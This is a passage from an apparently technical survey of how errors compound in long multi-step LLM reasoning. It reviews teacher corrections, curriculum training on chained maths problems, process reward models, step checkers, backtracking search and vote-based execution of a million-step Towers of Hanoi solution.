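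In rooms not used for training, the student's success rate rose from 65.7% after fine-tuning to 91.0% after one round of corrections. It then fell to 83.6% and rose again to 91.8%. Its teacher, GPT-4o, solved 65.7% without the extra information. The student also improved from 29.4% to 61.8% on a shopping task and from 60.3% to 71.8% on a coding task.

The results by task type are the best evidence here that corrections help more on longer tasks. In unfamiliar rooms, success at fetching one object rose from 66.7% to 87.5%, and success at fetching two rose from 35.3% to 94.1%. If the two fetches were independent, the one-object rates would predict a smaller rise for two objects, from 44% to 77%. Two-object tasks also improved more than one-object tasks in the rooms used for training (33 points against 11). But judging by the percentages, there were only 17 two-object games in the unfamiliar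 rooms, and tasks with a low initial success rate have more room to improve.

To remove the effect of a stronger teacher, Choudhury and Sodhi also had Llama 3 corrected by a copy of itself that had access to the hidden information. Its success rate rose from 65.7% to 82.1%, and to 91.8% after further rounds. The improvement therefore didn't require a stronger model, but it may have needed the hidden information, because a teacher without it might not know how to recover from the student's mistakes.

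Too much information made the corrections useless. A student whose teacher drew freely on it succeeded only 5.2% of the time, compared with 73.1% for a teacher that used very little and 91.0% for one in between. If the teacher knows that the mug is in the third drawer, it may simply tell the student to open that drawer, and the student cannot learn a rule for doing so. Their theorem expresses this as a limit on the student's average shortfall per step:

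shortfall ≤ μ · (ε + γ)

Here μ is recoverability. More rounds of training reduce γ but not ε, which measures how far the teacher's choices are from the closest policy available to a student without the information.

AgentPRM did almost as well in the same game with step scores and no corrections. The two experiments used different models and amounts of practice, but the similar results suggest that much of the benefit may come from feedback on the student's own games, whatever its form.

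None of these correction experiments tests the case in which Foster and colleagues expect behaviour cloning to be enough. The teachers were usually much larger than their students, and the self-taught student's teacher had information that the student could not see. In both cases the student probably could not reproduce the teacher's policy exactly, so fine-tuning could have failed even if errors did not accumulate. Repeating the DAgger experiments on tasks of several lengths, with an expert trained from the student's own starting model as Zhang and colleagues did, would help to show whether fine-tuning failed because errors accumulated or because the student could not copy the teacher.

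### Longer chains with only a final reward

Outcome rewards can also teach a model to handle longer chains. In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) joined GSM8K problems so that the answer to one supplies a number in the next. A chain might ask how much a babysitter earned, then use ten times that amount as the price of a wallet. They trained Qwen2.5-3B first on single problems, then on progressively longer chains of up to five, rewarding only the final answer.

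The table shows accuracy before and after training. The last two columns show each accuracy divided by the one in the row above. This ratio roughly estimates how often the model got the last problem right after getting the earlier ones right.

| Problems in the chain | Before | After | Last problem, before | Last problem, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 86.0% | | |
| 2 | 35.1% | 58.5% | 42% | 68% |
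| 3 | 20.1% | 36.4% | 57% | 62% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 18.8% | 33% | 52% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 9.8% | 53% | 52% |

The relative gain grows with chain length, from 4% on single problems to 67% on chains of two and about 175% on chains of five. In percentage points, the gain is largest for chains of two. Neither trend is conclusive, because the last two columns show that training helped most with the second problem and had an irregular effect on later ones. The irregularity is partly because the estimates for long chains depend on few successes.

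Before training, the model solved 82.8% of individual problems. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved 68.5% of chains of two, but it solved only about half that many. As explained earlier, errors that cause further errors cannot make flawless chains rarer, so the model must have been worse at the second problem even when it had solved the first. The second problem required it to carry a number forward and keep its place in a longer text, and Motwani and colleagues argue that such skills need practice on chains.

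Their theory explains why the order of training matters. With only a final reward, the training signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to N · s, where N is the number of attempts in a batch and s is the chance that a whole chain succeeds. Moving to longer chains only once the shorter ones are reliable keeps s from becoming tiny, so the batch size has to grow only in proportion to H. The theory gives the same growth for a step-level reward that gives credit for each step until the first mistake.

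Training on gradually longer chains of problems could in principle replace step rewards, although the main comparisons do not include a model trained on step rewards. The method also requires more than the final answer, because to train on chains of one, two and three problems, the trainer must know the answer at each of those points. This is much like checking intermediate results, and most long problems do not come with shorter versions whose answers are known.

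With the same amount of compute, training only on single problems left accuracy on chains of five problems at 3.9%, and training only on chains of five reduced it to 1.5%. Mixing all five lengths from the start reduced accuracy on chains of two from 35.1% to 12.7%. Scarce rewards do not obviously explain that drop, because two-fifths of the mixture was chains of one or two problems. The baseline may therefore have been badly tuned.

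The gradual method also helped with unchained problems. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after training on single GSM8K problems. On chains of six to eight problems, the trained model still did better than the original when each had 128 attempts. The original rarely or never produced the solutions that the trained model found, so training with the final reward seems to have done more than make existing successes more frequent.

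*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar limit to training on steps in isolation. The tasks are operations on data structures, such as inserting items into a list or a search tree. One group of models trained on single operations and another on sequences of 5 to 10, and both groups received a reward of 0 or 1 for the final result. The researchers then tested both groups on sequences of up to 30 operations.

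Models trained on sequences improved at both sequences and single operations, while models trained on single operations improved at those but gained little on sequences. The difference was larger when a sequence mixed insertions with deletions, where the models trained on single operations gained almost nothing however many times the task switched between the two. The difference was largest when a task split into branches whose results had to be combined at the end. Every model was almost perfect at the single operations in these branching tasks, but models trained only on single operations soon fell to nearly zero on the full task as its size grew.

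He and colleagues explain the result with a bound on the chance that a sequence fails:

P(failure) ≤ C · ε

where ε is the error rate on single operations in training, and C measures how well that training covers the situations in a correct sequence. C is at least H, the number of operations. If training covers the situations evenly and ε is 1%, the bound for 30 operations is 30%. If some situation is ten times as common in sequences as in training, C is 300 and the bound guarantees nothing. The reverse is easier. When a mistake in the first operation always ruins the result, a model that rarely fails on sequences must rarely fail on first operations.

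The bound counts failures only up to the first mistake, so it describes poor coverage of correct states, not the problems that follow an error. A step-level reward applied only to isolated steps would not remove those problems. The steps need to come from whole attempts, as they do in most PRM training.

The models trained on sequences also processed many more operations, which may explain some of their lead. Both groups trained for the same number of updates, but each sequence contained 5 to 10 operations.

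In another comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a model on worked solutions written by a program. It did well at the lengths it had trained on but much worse at longer ones, where reinforcement learning with a final reward held up better. This resembles compounding error, but it does not contradict Foster and colleagues' guarantee for behaviour cloning, which does not cover lengths absent from the recordings.

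A small test on tool use raises more doubt that accumulating errors are the explanation. Models trained on requests that needed one function call again did poorly on requests that needed several, while models trained on the latter did well on both. The requests that needed several calls came from a benchmark's "parallel" categories, in which the model issues the calls together and none depends on the result of another, so an error in one call would not spoil the input to the next.

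## Using step scores to stop errors while the model reasons

Software can also use step scores to correct errors while a model is writing, without further training. If a scorer rejects 94 + 30 = 114 and the software deletes the line, the model can try line 3 again before it divides by 4, so that later steps continue from correct text. This differs from DAgger, which teaches a learner what to do after a mistake, because a step checker is meant to remove the mistake before the model continues from it.

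### Ranking finished solutions

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), the best-known work on step scores, tested something weaker. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected GPT-4's solutions to MATH problems and had people label each step as positive, negative or neutral. They trained a PRM on these labels and released about 800,000 of them as PRM800K. As recently as September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* trained on part of this data.

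To test the PRM, Lightman and colleagues sampled many complete solutions to each problem and used the PRM to select one. They used 500 problems from MATH's test set and moved the other 4,500 into the training data. The selected solution had the right final answer on 78% of problems. A reward model trained on final answers did worse, and OpenAI reported that the gap widened as the number of solutions per problem increased. A larger sample is a harder test of a scorer because it probably contains more wrong solutions that look convincing.

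The result is only weak evidence about compounding error in training, because the generator never trained on the step scores. The solutions were also short. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) reports 1,152 steps in a sample of 150 test problems, an average of 7.7 per solution, and 11.2% of the steps were wrong.

Ranking complete solutions stops working when the chains are long. Suppose a model makes independent errors on 1% of steps and a problem needs 1,000 correct steps. If the model generates 1,000 complete solutions, there is only a 4% chance that at least one is flawless, so even a perfect ranker would usually have no correct solution to select. If a perfect checker tested every step as it was written, the model would need only about ten retries to finish a correct solution.

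### The arithmetic of a step checker

Let ε be the model's error rate per step and c the fraction of errors that the checker catches. If the model successfully redoes every rejected step, the remaining error rate is about ε(1−c) per step. If ε is 1% and c is 90%, the remaining rate is 0.1%, and the 50% horizon rises from about 69 steps to about 690.

Checkers also raise false alarms. Let f be the fraction of correct steps that the checker rejects. If the model makes a fresh attempt after each rejection and keeps the first one that passes, the share of accepted steps that are wrong is

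ε(1−c) / [ε(1−c) + (1−ε)(1−f)]

With f at 10%, the 50% horizon is still about 620 steps and the model needs only 1.12 attempts per step on average, so random false alarms do little harm. Systematic false alarms can do much more, because if a PRM rejected every correct way of writing some step, the model would keep trying until a wrong line passed. If that happened at 1% of steps, the horizon would be about 63 steps, which is shorter than with no checker.

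Redoing a step is also least reliable on the steps the model most often gets wrong. An average error rate of 1% may come mostly from a few hard steps. If a checker catches 90% of errors and raises no false alarms, a step that the model gets right in 99% of attempts ends up wrong 0.1% of the time. This rises to 9% for a step it gets right in half of its attempts, and to 47% for one it gets right in a tenth of them.

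The checker may also share the model's mistakes, especially if both are versions of the same language model. If it always approves 20% of the model's errors but catches all the others, the error rate cannot fall below 0.2% per step, so the horizon cannot exceed about 350 steps.

Checks that do not rely on a language model's judgement could reduce this overlap. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts PRMs with programs that check whether a step's output has the declared type. Such a program is exact but may test very little. For example, a type check would accept 114 as the sum of 94 and 30 because 114 is a number. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to label steps, then trains a verifier on those labels to read proofs in ordinary language. The trained verifier can still make mistakes, even though its labels come from a mechanical check.

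### How a scorer's errors compound in search

Some search methods use the score as a number instead of a verdict. They extend a solution one step at a time, choosing each candidate with a probability proportional to

(the model's probability of the step) × (the estimated value of the solution with that step added)

Using exact step scores to guide the model gives the same mix of good answers as sampling whole solutions and throwing away the bad ones, and it can be exponentially faster. But *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that small errors in the scores can build up over the steps.

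In their example, a model writes H letters, each equally likely to be a, b or c, and a string is valid if it contains no c. An ideal search would write a and b equally often. Suppose the scorer overrates every valid string ending in a by 10%, so that the search picks a 52.4% of the time. The total variation distance between the resulting distribution and the ideal one is about 19% for strings of 100 letters, 55% for 1,000 and 98% for 10,000. The search still writes only valid strings, so the scorer's bias affects only how often each one appears.

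A late score harms the search more directly. Suppose a PRM gives a high score to the incorrect step 94 + 30 = 114 and a low score only when line 4 produces half a pencil. A search that never goes back can then choose only among continuations of the error. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the scores lag one step behind, so all candidates for the next step get the same score and the search does no better than the unguided model.

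Their algorithm, VGB, can delete the last step as well as add one, and it chooses between these moves in proportion to their weights. The weight on deleting the last step is the estimated value of the current text. The weight on adding a particular step is the model's probability of that step times the estimated value of the text with that step added. (VGB also stays where it is half the time, which the proof needs.) Suppose the PRM gives the solution a value of 0.8 after the line with 114, but the possible next lines have an average value of only 0.05. When VGB next moves, it deletes the line with probability 0.8/0.85, or 94%. If the values were exact, the average after the next step would equal the current value, and VGB would delete a step on half of its moves.

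This corrects the scorer's errors because the same score affects both how likely the search is to add a line and how likely it is to delete it. If a line is overrated, both become more likely. In the long run, how often VGB reaches one finished answer relative to another depends only on the two answers' probabilities under the model and their final rewards.

Suppose every estimated value is within a factor of 1 + ε_V of the true one, and the final reward is known exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB then comes as close as desired to the ideal distribution after a number of moves of order

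H² · (1 + ε_V)⁴

ignoring logarithmic factors. It may stop in the middle of a solution, and rerunning it until it stops at a complete one raises the total to order H³, though a modified version gets back to H². For 100 steps, H² is 10,000 moves, compared with 100 for a search that only goes forward. Backtracking thus replaces an error that grows with the horizon with a computing cost that does.

The condition on the scores is hard to meet. If a partial solution has a 0.1% chance of success and the PRM puts it at 1%, the estimate is ten times too high, even though the difference is less than one percentage point. Training a scorer to minimise squared error, a common method, barely penalises this mistake. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can have a useful guarantee if only the absolute size of the errors is limited.

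Forward-only search avoids the build-up of errors if the scores are the exact values for some reward, even a slightly wrong one. Implicit PRMs have this property because their scores come from the ratio of two models' probabilities. This may explain why they seem to guide step-by-step search better than PRMs that output a value directly.

The experiments with VGB were small. On bracket strings of 32 symbols, it achieved a better combination of accuracy and variety than standard searches. With a half-billion-parameter Qwen model writing test cases for Python functions, it came closer to the ideal distribution of test lengths but had no clear advantage on two other measures. The improvements mostly required extra computation, and none of the tasks was a long mathematical problem.

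### Checkers that can give up

A system can also stop when it finds no acceptable next step. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, assume that after any correct partial solution, the model has a probability of at least α of writing a correct next step. Alone, it may complete a correct solution with probability only α^H, which is about one in a million for an α of 50% and 20 steps. With a checker, the model attempts each step up to

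(1/α) · ln(H/δ)

times and keeps the first attempt that passes. If none passes, the system answers "I don't know". For an α of 10%, 100 steps and a δ of 1%, the limit is 93 attempts per step. With a perfect checker, the system would complete at least 99% of solutions and need about 10 attempts per step on average.

The checker has to learn from labelled steps, and the theorem treats its two kinds of mistake separately. Let M_s be the most wrong steps it can accept during training, and M_c the most correct steps it can reject. For a chosen overall error ε, the trained system gives a wrong solution with probability at most

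ε_s = ε · M_s / (M_s + M_c)

and rejects a correct step with probability at most ε_c, which has M_c in the numerator instead. If M_s is 1, M_c is 99 and ε is 10%, at most 0.1% of problems get a wrong solution, while false alarms affect up to 9.9%. The system may also answer "I don't know" on problems where the model does not meet the α condition. These limits apply to whole problems, so they do not multiply with the number of steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors, training takes at most about (M_s + M_c)/ε problems to train on, though the number of labels grows with H.

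A checker that must never accept a wrong step may reject many correct ones. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 possible steps is wrong and the checker starts with no information about which one. It can reject all 999 correct steps before it identifies the wrong one. If it is allowed to accept a wrong step once, it can instead approve every step until it makes that mistake.

Distribution shift affects the checker as well as the model. After a false alarm, in which the checker rejects a correct step, the model may propose steps it would not otherwise write. Sessions run by a perfect checker contain no false alarms, so a checker trained only on those sessions has no examples of what follows one. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which a checker trained this way on m sessions either rejects correct steps in a constant fraction of new sessions or accepts wrong steps in a fraction of order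 d/m, where d measures the complexity of the class of checkers. If the checker instead trains on sessions it runs itself, as in DAgger, it accepts wrong steps in a fraction of order 1/m, ignoring logarithmic factors, and raises false alarms in a fraction of order d/m.

Foster and colleagues' theorem concerns total error, so it does not rule out this advantage. Here interaction shifts mistakes from accepting wrong steps, which can ruin a solution, to rejecting correct ones, which may only require another attempt.

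The guarantees hold only if the class of checkers contains a perfect one. The labels must also reflect progress, or the model could fill a solution with correct but useless lines. Balcan and colleagues note that their algorithms may not be computationally efficient.

### A million steps decided by vote

Agreement between repeated attempts can replace a trained checker. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Their system correctly made all 1,048,575 moves in the shortest solution for 20 disks. Leading reasoning models tested in 2025 rarely got beyond five or six disks, which need 31 and 63 moves, when they wrote out the whole solution themselves.

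Each call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, handled a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. For each move, the system collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If each attempt is right with probability p and there is only one competing answer, the right answer wins the vote with probability

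1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

The table raises this to the power of 1,048,575 to give the chance of solving the whole puzzle.

| Required lead, k | 0.1% error per attempt | 1% error per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 35% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 98.9% |

The run used a lead of 3. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of H, so the number of calls grows as H log H. If each call covered several moves, the expected cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call, because long answers rarely match exactly.

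Voting helps only if the right answer is the most likely one. If the model gets a move right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise, voting until one answer leads by 3 lowers its chance of choosing the right move to 23%. A checker like that of Balcan and colleagues could still help, because it only has to identify the right move when the model proposes it.

The errors also have to be nearly independent. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves and found none that it got wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded badly formatted answers and those that reached 750 tokens, which reduced these shared errors. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

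The puzzle suited the method in other ways. A short description of the disks contains everything relevant from earlier moves, so no call had to read a long history. The error rate per move stayed stable as the number of disks increased. Each position has one correct move under the given strategy, which makes votes easy to compare. In the pencil problem, by contrast, the model has to work out which calculation comes next, and two correct lines may use different words.

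Meyerson and colleagues describe their experiment as a test of carrying out a plan, not devising one. They have begun testing a version in which models also decide how to divide the task, and early results on multiplying large numbers are promising. It is not yet known whether important problems can generally be divided into steps this small.
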